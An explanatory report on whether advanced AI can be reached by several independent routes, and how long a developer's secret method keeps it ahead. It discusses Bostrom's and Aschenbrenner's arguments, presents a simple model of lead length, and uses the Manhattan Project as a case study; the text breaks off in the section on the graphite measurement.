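# Can advanced AI be reached by many independent routes? What the answer means for a developer's secret recipe

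## What a claim to a secret recipe says

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models rarely publish all of their methods, and some say that an unpublished method explains why they are ahead or soon will be. A model's recipe is everything a developer needs to turn computing power and data into that model. A secret recipe is a part of it that rivals lack and that the developer says explains its lead. The value of such a secret depends on how many different technical approaches would lead to advanced AI, which people disagree about. Rivals can use another approach if there are many, but they may have to wait for the secret to leak if there are few.

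When a developer says it has a method nobody else has, outsiders must judge how long the method will keep it ahead. Investors are making that judgment now, with large sums. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 "neolabs", independent laboratories that AI researchers have set up after leaving established companies. Together, the 29 had raised $23 billion within two years, and fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product. One such laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, had no product when the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in it, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). A rival must make the same judgment before choosing whether to copy the method, look for another or buy more chips. A government must make it before spending money to protect or steal the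 method.

The claim has four parts: the method works; rivals do not have it; the method, rather than money or chips, accounts for the developer's advantage; and rivals will not soon get it or something as good. American trade-secret law requires less. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, defines a trade secret as usable information that is valuable and secret enough to give an actual or potential economic advantage over others. A method can meet that definition today and be worthless next month, because the law forbids theft but lets rivals work out the method for themselves. The investor is paying mostly for the fourth part, which the definition does not cover.

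### How a model is made

A present-day language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The model's architecture specifies which operations the function performs, in what order, and how information passes from one token to another. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

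The parameters start out as random numbers, and the model's first predictions are gibberish. In pretraining the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. At each position a training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers follow the progress of this stage with a number, perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token on average, with lower scores better, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. In symbols, if the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually occurred, its perplexity over n tokens is

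exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ ).

Perplexity would be 8 for a model that always gave the true next token a one-in-eight chance, and 1 for a model that was always certain and right.

The amount of arithmetic needed to train a model is its training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the standard approximation C = 6 × N × D, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

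A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. The developer next trains it on examples of good answers, which a stronger "teacher" model may have written. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. Then, in reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks whose results can be checked, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that must pass certain tests. The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the token sequences in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. After enough rounds, the model is better at the tasks, sometimes using methods that none of the example answers showed. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, follows the researcher Nathan Lambert in arguing that reasoning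 across a range of tasks typically requires this kind of trial and error at large scale, so distillation alone is unlikely to produce it.

A developer can keep almost any of this private. The general architecture often becomes public, but the details usually don't. Everyone has access to the raw text of the web, but not to a developer's choices about what to discard and in what proportions to mix the rest. The practice tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning are private unless someone publishes them. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence as examples of a company's "secret sauce". Even a record of results can be sensitive. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it published its perplexity over time "despite its competitive sensitivity".

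Compute is the exception because a developer gains little by hiding how much it used. Any rival with enough money and chips can use as much. If compute accounts for most of a developer's lead, the third part of the claim is false, however well the developer guards its methods.

### Three kinds of secret

The most ambitious claim is that a developer has a new kind of system. The developer is then like the only shopkeeper in town with a refrigerator, while the others keep food cool with blocks of ice. The refrigerator can freeze meat, which no amount of plain ice can do. Competitors who want frozen meat must find out how a refrigerator works or invent some other machine.

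A developer might make the more modest claim that its secret saves compute. Suppose another shopkeeper has found a way to line an icebox so that it stays as cold with a third of the ice. Competitors can match that box right away by buying three times as much ice. Researchers express such a saving as a compute-efficiency factor. A developer with factor k and compute C does as well as a rival with compute k × C and no secret. The secret therefore protects its holder only while rivals lack the money or chips to make up the difference. A developer with a threefold saving would still be behind a rival with ten times its compute.

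In AI, the same innovation can be of one kind at a small scale and the other at a large scale. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so the factor k grows with scale. A rival without the innovation might make up the difference at one size by spending three times as much, but need to spend thirty times as much at a larger size. The rival may be unable to afford that, and would then need the innovation itself, as with the refrigerator.

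Negative knowledge, which is knowing what does not work, can also be valuable. Daily Journal's *Protecting what not to do as a negative trade secret* repeats Thomas Edison's possibly apocryphal remark that he had found 10,000 ways that would not work. If Edison's assistant had left for a competitor, the competitor could have started at attempt 10,001. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes three months to try. Trying them one at a time takes five and a half trials on average, or sixteen and a half months, while a developer who already knows eight of the dead ends needs an average of one and a half trials, or four and a half months.

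American law was slow to protect knowledge of what fails. The first *Restatement of Torts* (1939) required a trade secret to be in active use, which excluded failed attempts. *Severed Knowledge* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, dates the change to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, whose commentary expressly includes information with negative value. *Transforming the Pile of Junk* (Ferzacca, 2020) points out that engineers who change jobs will think of a failed attempt as part of their own experience, while the former employer may have a legal claim to it. Daily Journal adds that courts have found the line hard to draw, because general skill and experience belong to the employee. Whatever the courts decide, nobody can make a researcher forget which experiments failed, so this kind of secret easily passes to a new employer.

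Knowledge of what fails is also expensive to acquire in AI. Most of the compute that AI companies pay for goes into experiments, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can learn from other companies' successes. The essay takes this as a sign that followers cannot avoid most of the cost of search. The spending figures do not show how much of that search repeated others' failures, so they give a maximum for what a list of dead ends would save but no minimum.

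### Routes, leads and independence

A route is a technical approach that would produce a given capability if someone pursued it far enough. A dead end looks just as promising at the start and also takes effort, but does not produce the capability. A lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

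A developer's first success is an existence proof, because it shows rivals that the goal can be reached even when the method stays hidden. Epoch AI calls the result a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories see a breakthrough and put great effort into repeating it. Its example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without access to the specific architecture or training innovations. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. The team did have some hints, since DeepMind had disclosed some general features of the design, and existence proofs in AI usually come with hints of this sort.

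People often count too many independent routes. Two routes are independent only if the failure of one leaves the other's chances unchanged. Suppose ten routes each have a 20 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If all ten rest on a single assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20 per cent, the same as for a single route. Two companies that both pretrain transformers on web text and differ only in their reinforcement learning are closer to the second case, because whatever stops pretraining from working will stop both.

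Most real cases lie in between. Suppose two routes, A and B, share an assumption that has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each route works with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the other. If it is false, neither works. Each route therefore starts with a 40 per cent chance. If A fails, that is evidence against the shared assumption, and B's chance drops to about 13 per cent. If A succeeds, that is an existence proof. The assumption must be true, so B's chance doubles to 80 per cent. Dependence between routes makes it less likely that anybody reaches the goal, but more likely that a second arrival follows the first.

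### Two views and three questions

On one view, several distinct routes lead to advanced AI. A developer that keeps its method secret therefore hides only one of them, and capable rivals will soon get there by another. Secrecy may delay them for a while, but it cannot preserve the developer's lead.

On the other view, only a few of the many possible routes work. A developer that finds one has completed a long and costly search that rivals cannot quickly repeat, so it has good reason to guard what it knows. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a prominent advocate of guarding such knowledge.

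Both sides tend to answer three questions at once. The first is whether advanced AI will arrive at all. The number of independent routes directly affects the answer, as in the calculation with ten of them, and Bostrom was addressing this question when he made the point that there are many paths. The second is who will arrive first. That depends on who is furthest along a route that works, and so on money, compute, staff and luck. Extra routes matter here mainly because a surprise could come from more places.

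The number of routes to advanced AI does not determine how long the first developer will be the only one to have it. If one route takes two years and the only other takes fifteen, advanced AI is more likely to arrive than if there were a single route, but the lead may still last thirteen years. A lead can also be short when there is only one route. An Epoch AI essay describes three ways a developer with less compute can keep up: inventing its own methods, rebuilding a rival's methods, or training on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation). According to the essay, only invention could take the developer past the frontier, while the other two help it catch up. Neither rebuilding nor distillation requires a second route. Both take time, though, and even a follower that learned the whole recipe on the day of release would still have to do a training run, which the essay assumes takes three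 months.

Whether a lead is long enough depends on its purpose. Epoch AI estimates that models whose parameters anyone can download trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Four months may be far too short for a decisive strategic advantage, unless progress becomes very fast. But it can be a large part of the time in which a company's product earns money. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic nonetheless warned investors in its prospectus that the differences among advanced models may narrow.

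Seven cases are relevant to the dispute because each involves either several routes to one result or a test of a secret. The builders of the wartime atomic bomb pursued more than one route at a time, one of which failed at great expense. The transformer has competitors that may or may not be separate routes, and AI systems have reached the same standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by different methods. Rivals had to try to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview without having seen the recipes. A collection of 809 language models makes it possible to estimate how much a developer's own methods contribute. Safe Superintelligence has yet to show whether its method works. Any such selection is biased, probably toward secrets that did not last, because a secret that outsiders never hear of leaves no record to study.

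## The two arguments, and a model of how long a lead lasts

### Bostrom's many paths

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that several paths lead to superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans in virtually every area. Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), lists the alternatives to ordinary AI: fast computer emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, interfaces between brains and machines, and vast networks of people and machines. If one path fails, people can still get there by another, so having several should make us more confident that somebody will succeed. Bostrom took the same view in a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, and added that we don't know which path will get there first.

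These paths have little in common. A biological obstacle to genetic enhancement, for example, would not stop anyone from writing software. But the paths would probably also take very different lengths of time, and Bostrom thought AI the most plausible of them, according to Brundage. A company that had built advanced AI would have little reason to worry about a rival pursuing genetic enhancement, because the enhanced children would take years to grow up. It would worry more about a second route within AI, which another company could follow with the staff and chips it already has. We can't tell from Bostrom's list whether such a route exists.

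Routes within AI are also more likely to share assumptions. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67 per cent if they are independent, and 20 per cent if they either all work or all fail. Once somebody shows that one particular route works, the chance that at least one of the other four works too is 59 per cent if they are independent, but if they all work or all fail, the other four must work.

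Some obstacles might block even Bostrom's very different paths. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI research could one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. If so, brain emulations and enhanced humans would hit it too.

### Frontrunners and followers

In a later chapter, Bostrom discussed how far ahead the first project would be. In the past technology races he compared, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Two famous races fit that range. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. The first Soviet atomic test came four years after the first American one. Comparing races is biased,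 though, because it leaves out any technology that only one party ever built, which would not look like a race.

A gap matters more the faster the leader improves during it. Suppose a follower is three months behind and both projects improve at the same steady pace. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Bostrom took the possibility of very fast improvement seriously, so he thought an ordinary gap could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, even over a follower whose own rapid improvement had already begun.

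Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, contributed a dissenting view to Grace's summary. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is enormous. It will also usually sell or lease the technology, because the technology is more useful at a larger scale. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is just over thirteen doublings, which would take about three months at one doubling a week, or thirteen years at one a year.

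A reader objected that a project could dominate the world without producing half of the world's output, for instance by stealing what others produce. Christiano replied that this would work only if the project were better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force.

Brundage quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could pull far ahead. Hanson argued that being intelligent means being good at many mental tasks by using many good modules, and that there is "no one place to improve it". Grace quotes him recalling that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that researchers were "mostly rediscovering variations on what others found before". If that is still true, a secret architecture is worth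 little. But Hanson had left the field twenty years before he wrote this, so his experience didn't include the transformer, whose savings in compute grow with scale.

Bostrom saw no conflict between many paths to advanced AI and one dominant project. Anyone who argues that many paths will make leads short must also assume that different projects will finish at about the same time. The history of science offers some evidence on that assumption.

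### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once a culture has the necessary ingredients. In the 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because other researchers who were close behind gave up when they saw the result in print. On this view, a developer that keeps its method secret should expect others with the same training and background knowledge to reinvent it.

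A list of duplicated discoveries is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made. Suppose there are a hundred possible discoveries and each of a hundred researchers makes one at random. On average, about 26 of the discoveries will be made by two or more researchers, which is enough for an impressive list, but about 37 will be made by only one researcher and about 37 by nobody.

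The famous examples also involve long leads. Newton worked out his calculus about ten years before Leibniz did and published little of it at the time. Darwin had the idea of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace wrote to him about it. Historians call these discoveries simultaneous, but a ten-year lead would be enormous for an AI company. Far more people work on AI now than worked on those problems then, so the gaps should be shorter today, though we can't estimate how much shorter from the old cases.

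Independent discoverers sometimes take the same route. Darwin and Wallace both took the idea of a struggle for existence from Thomas Malthus's essay on population, and they reached the same theory by much the same route. Their case is therefore stronger evidence that rivals will rediscover a secret than that many methods work.

### Intelligence in separate lineages

Biology provides a more direct argument that working designs for intelligence are common. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this argument by contrasting two possibilities. In one, many simple algorithms for intelligence are easy to find, and small improvements lead all the way from primitive nervous systems to human brains. In the other, workable algorithms are so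 rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence.

We can't tell which is true from our own existence, because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. However rare intelligence is, any beings that can wonder about it will find that evolution produced it on their planet. But the effect guarantees only that one success, not that observers will find similar abilities in animals outside their own ancestry, so such animals do count as evidence.

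Several animal lineages evolved complex abilities independently of ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Getting from a simple nervous system to this level of ability seems not to have taken extraordinary luck.

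Shulman and Bostrom also drew on the timing of evolution. If human intelligence required n unlikely steps in sequence, each normally taking longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, with perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years still to come. With seven such steps, only about 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early, and with hundreds, almost none would have. The number of such steps was therefore probably small.

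The argument's strength depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. The reasoning so far relies on the self-sampling assumption, which treats each of us as a random sample from all observers. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which also favours theories on which more observers exist. Someone who accepted both assumptions and began undecided between easy and hard evolution would end up considering easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

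They also list ways the evidence from animals could mislead us. Octopus or crow intelligence may rest on algorithms that do not scale up to the human level, just as a chess program cannot easily learn to do anything else. All these animals also inherited nervous systems, which arose only once and may have been very hard to evolve. In this report's terms, the lineages are dependent routes because they all rely on neurons.

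The evidence from animals is also of little help in estimating how long a lead lasts. Only one lineage reached the human level, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whichever species gets there first may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids, and occupy the niche that a second such species would need. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a biological dead end, in which an early type of nervous system spreads everywhere, cannot scale up, and leaves no room for a better one. They say engineers might get stuck in a similar way, although people can abandon an approach and try another more easily than evolution can.

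### Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that AI companies were about to discover methods that would put them far ahead of anyone who lacked them. Until a couple of years earlier, he wrote, researchers had published everything. The basic idea of training ever larger transformers on internet text was public, and so were many of the refinements. Many companies therefore had fairly good models, whose quality depended mostly on how much money each company had raised and how many chips it had bought. But the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances, and nearly all progress at the frontier now happened inside them.

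He next argued that the published method would stop working. Large language models need huge amounts of text, and the supply is limited. Once developers reach this "data wall", even far more compute will not give them a better model. The leading laboratories were already looking for ways past it, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material generated by models). Aschenbrenner expected them to find something like the self-play of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that became better at Go by playing against itself. Developers without the new method would not get past the data wall.

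Aschenbrenner also estimated the value of such secrets. Better methods had been cutting the compute needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and concluded that the methods they discovered on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, American export controls on chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories by perhaps a factor of three. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months if American laboratories did not protect their methods.

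The figure of 10 to 100 depends on the assumption that American laboratories are years ahead. At half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage is two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage is four. The calculation therefore converts an assumed lead in time into compute, and is not evidence that rivals would need two to four years to find the same improvements. The data wall is a separate and stronger argument. It makes the new method more like the refrigerator than the better-lined icebox, because a rival without the method could not compensate by buying more chips.

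A critic can reply that developers can overcome the shortage of data by spending money. They have used most of the text that was cheap to collect, but they can pay for more, for example by hiring experts to write it. On this view, the richest developer will have the most data as well as the most compute, and insight will matter less. Compute also helps a company find new methods, because most of it goes into experiments. If the critic is right, a rich company without the secret may overtake a poorer one that has it. Aschenbrenner thought that China might eventually build more computing centres than the United States, which is one reason he did not want to rely on compute.

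Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on rivals being unable to find a way past the wall by themselves, but he does not show that few ways exist, and he names more than one that the laboratories were trying. His historical example is the wartime German bomb project, which made a damaging mistake about graphite that an unpublished American measurement would have corrected. He predicted that AI laboratories would diverge in a similar way, and the release of Claude Mythos Preview later tested that prediction.

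Other critics doubt that anyone can keep such secrets, and much of what Situational Awareness reports about the laboratories supports them. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets. Researchers talked about them at parties in San Francisco, and a Chinese company could offer any of these researchers $100 million to change jobs. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had tried to recruit nearly every author of a Google paper about its Gemini model by email. According to a US indictment, a Google employee stole code by pasting it into Apple Notes and saving the notes as PDFs.

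Aschenbrenner replied that these failures came from carelessness that the laboratories could correct. Many people may know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens need to know how to make it work. A company can vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret mathematical strategies. Several people had told him that they could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He conceded that a security programme that slowed a company's work by 10 per cent might hurt its ability to compete with other companies. But he argued that the United States as a whole would be better off improving its methods at 90 per cent of the speed than having China steal them immediately.

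The comparison with trading firms only partly supports his argument. It shows that well-paid employees can keep a secret that would take an hour to explain. But an AI company, unlike a trading firm, sells the public access to what it has developed, and rivals can study the model's outputs or train on them. The general idea can also be enough for a capable rival, as it was for the academic team that built RoseTTAFold from hints about AlphaFold 2.

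### A simple model

Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's arguments differ on how common working approaches are and how easily rivals can copy one. A simple model shows how each factor affects the length of a lead. Suppose there are N developers, each developer tests k approaches a year, and a share q of all approaches works. Each developer then finds an average of kq working approaches a year. If k is 4 and q is 1/20, the rate is 0.2 a year, and a developer working alone would need five years on average to find one.

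Once one developer has succeeded, N − 1 are still searching. The model treats every attempt as a fresh draw, so a developer that has already failed forty times is no closer to success than one that has just started. Each of the others therefore still succeeds at the rate kq, and together they succeed at the rate (N − 1)kq. When something happens at an average rate of r times a year, the average wait for it is 1/r years. The average lead in years is therefore

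1 / ((N − 1)kq).

Followers may also be able to copy. After the first success they can hire the winner's staff, steal its files, study its product or train on its outputs. Suppose that each follower manages this at an average rate of m a year. It now has two ways to succeed, by search and by copying, and the rates add up to kq + m. The average lead becomes

1 / ((N − 1)(kq + m)).

The table gives results for assumed numbers, which are illustrations and not estimates. Each developer tests four approaches a year. In the last column, each follower copies at a rate of 0.8 a year, so a given follower would take 15 months on average to copy.

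| Developers | Share of approaches that work | Average lead without copying | Average lead with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 20 | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 | 1 in 200 | 120 months | 2.9 months |
| 2 | 1 in 20 | 60 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 600 months | 14.6 months |

With six developers and no copying, the lead becomes ten times longer if working approaches are ten times rarer, but with copying it grows by only half a month. Each of the five followers takes 15 months on average to copy the leader, but the lead ends once any of them succeeds, and the first copy arrives after three months on average. The average lead therefore cannot exceed three months, however rare working approaches are.

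Scarce routes therefore protect a lead only while copying is slow. Suppose better security cuts the copying rate to 0.1 a year, so a given follower would need ten years on average to copy the leader. With six developers, the average lead is then 8 months if one approach in twenty works and 20 months if one in two hundred does. Under these assumptions, security is worth more to the developer when working approaches are rare, because rivals that cannot copy are unlikely to find one themselves.

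The number of rivals matters as well, and a developer could gain more from competitors going bankrupt than from better security. Without copying, and with one approach in twenty working, the average lead is 12 months if there are six developers and 60 months if there are two.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead by one to two years, rather than one to two months, so that it would have time to make advanced AI safe. With six developers, a one-year average lead requires kq + m to be no more than 0.2. If one approach in twenty works, search alone brings the sum to 0.2, so there can be no copying. If one in two hundred works, copying must take a follower at least five and a half years on average. A one-year lead is much easier to achieve if there are only two developers, one American and one Chinese. In the table, the lead is then one year even with copying at 0.8 a year. So whether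 his goal is realistic depends partly on whether each country's companies count as one developer or several.

A leak can shorten a lead even if it doesn't reveal the whole method. Suppose that one approach in two hundred works and that nobody can copy the winner's method. If the winner then leaks a hint that lets its five rivals rule out nine-tenths of the approaches without discarding any that work, one in twenty of the remaining approaches works, and the average lead falls from 120 months to 12. A departing employee who remembers which approaches failed could give rivals the same help.

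The time to the first success also helps predict how long the lead will last. All N developers are searching at the start, so the average wait for the first success is 1/(Nkq) years. With six developers, that is 10 months if one approach in twenty works and 100 months if one in two hundred does. Someone who began by thinking the two shares equally likely, and then saw a success within 10 months, should give the larger share a probability of about 87 per cent. A company that finds its secret soon after everybody starts looking therefore has reason to expect that others will find it too.

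Individual leads vary a great deal around these averages. When the average lead is 12 months, a given lead has a 22 per cent chance of ending within three months and a 14 per cent chance of lasting more than two years. The length of a single lead is therefore weak evidence of how many approaches work.

### What the model leaves out

Real developers are not equal. Suppose the six developers still have a combined success rate of 1.2 a year, but one, with more money and chips, accounts for 0.7 and the others for 0.1 each. The strong developer will be first 58 per cent of the time, and its lead will then average two years, because only weak rivals remain. When a weak developer is first, its lead will average about 11 months. The overall average is between 18 and 19 months, compared with 12 when all are equal. A long lead may therefore be due to the leader's resources, even if the leader attributes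 it to a secret recipe.

Developers also learn from failure, and a sensible one does not test the same approach twice. Suppose that exactly one of twenty approaches works, and that each of six developers tries them in its own random order at four a year. Each developer then finds the working approach within five years. The average lead without copying falls from 12 months to about eight and a half, because the other developers have also been ruling out approaches. If developers shared their failures, they would find the working approach even sooner. But if they all start with the same mistaken idea of where to look, they may all search for years without finding it.

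Training time can also add to the lead. If the copying rate includes none of the three months that Epoch AI assumes for a training run, the average lead grows from 2.4 months to 5.4. A follower could shorten the delay by having chips and data ready, or by having already started a run that it can adapt. As copying gets faster, training time makes up a larger share of the lead, and that share doesn't depend on the developer keeping a secret.

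The model also treats success as all or nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that this suits the atomic bomb, because a country without one had only ordinary explosives, but it compares AI to the stealth bomber. America's enemies had no stealth bombers, but their planes were only slightly worse and less stealthy. Likewise, except in the most extreme scenarios, a developer two years behind in AI will have a somewhat worse model, which may be good enough for many customers.

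## The atomic bomb: several routes, one costly dead end

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, started before anyone knew which of several methods would work. A bomb needed either a rare form of uranium or plutonium, an element that scientists had discovered only in 1941. The rare uranium makes up less than 1 per cent of the natural metal and is very hard to separate from the rest. Making plutonium in quantity required nuclear reactors, and nobody had yet built one that worked.

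### Several horses

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium by 1941. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, wrote to his colleague Vannevar Bush that the five methods then under development looked equally promising. He added that unforeseen delays might still make some six months or a year slower than others, so dropping two or three might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The committee in charge could not pick the best method either, and nine days later it recommended pushing every method as fast as possible, according to an official history reproduced by the Nuclear Museum.

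That autumn the committee considered staking everything on the electromagnetic method, which was then ahead, but Conant talked it out of the idea, according to the same official history, *The Manhattan Project*. In November the leaders sent two uranium methods and the plutonium reactors to full-scale construction without waiting for pilot plants. They were still extremely uncertain about the basics. When General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the scientists how accurate their estimate of the material needed for a bomb was, they said it was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

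The costs below run to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Route | What became of it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium by gaseous diffusion | Built at full scale and used | $512 million |
| Uranium by the electromagnetic method | Built at full scale and used | $478 million |
| Uranium by thermal diffusion | Rejected at first, revived in 1944 and used | $16 million |
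| Uranium by centrifuge | Abandoned by early 1944 | Not listed separately |
| Plutonium from graphite reactors | Built at full scale and used | $390 million |
| Heavy water, a back-up to graphite | Not needed on a large scale | $27 million |

The whole project cost $1.89 billion, and the three uranium plants accounted for just over half of that. Plutonium alone would have produced a bomb by the same date, since the first test, on 16 July 1945, and the Nagasaki bomb both used it. Someone who had known in 1942 which route to fund could therefore have saved about a billion dollars. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, received only 4 per cent of the money.

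A year before the test, though, plutonium had looked like the wrong choice. Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a simple bomb design that it hoped to use with both plutonium and uranium. In July 1944 its scientists concluded that the design would never work with plutonium. This was the project's costly dead end, because it threatened to make the entire investment in plutonium worthless. The design still suited uranium, but the uranium plants were far behind schedule and the project didn't yet have enough uranium for a bomb.

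The project recovered because a small group at Los Alamos had been working from the start on a second, more difficult design as a back-up. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the staff around it within two weeks. Having two materials also helped because they posed different problems. Uranium was fairly well understood but hard to separate, while plutonium was easier to separate but almost unknown, so a setback with one was little reason to expect a setback with the other. The routes were not fully independent, because they all depended on a bomb needing only a manageable amount of material. If it had needed more than that, every plant would have been useless.

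The project was less good at recognising dead ends. Its leaders had rejected thermal diffusion early on as unpromising, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested that it could do part of the enrichment and pass its product to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant. As Lenfle points out, the managers had been treating the methods as competitors when they could have combined them.

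Dropping the centrifuge was a bigger misjudgement, at least in the long run. The official history says the project's leaders cancelled it in November 1942, while the Department of Energy says they kept up limited support until January 1944. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* found that by then engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and smaller units had performed nearly as well as theory predicted. Decades later, centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, which had been the project's most expensive route. Knowledge of what failed can therefore be wrong, or right only for someone in a hurry. A spy who stole the project's list of failures in 1944 would have learned to avoid what turned out to be the best method.

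### The graphite measurement

The best-known story about negative knowledge in this period concerns the German project. The kind of reactor both sides wanted needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite, a common form of carbon, and heavy water, which was scarce and expensive. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at Columbia University measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got an encouraging result. Leo Szilard, a physicist campaigning for secrecy, asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed.

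In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg. Their figure was too high, and Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable. The German project turned to heavy water and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Aschenbrenner relies on this story in Situational Awareness, where he calls the choice of heavy water decisive.

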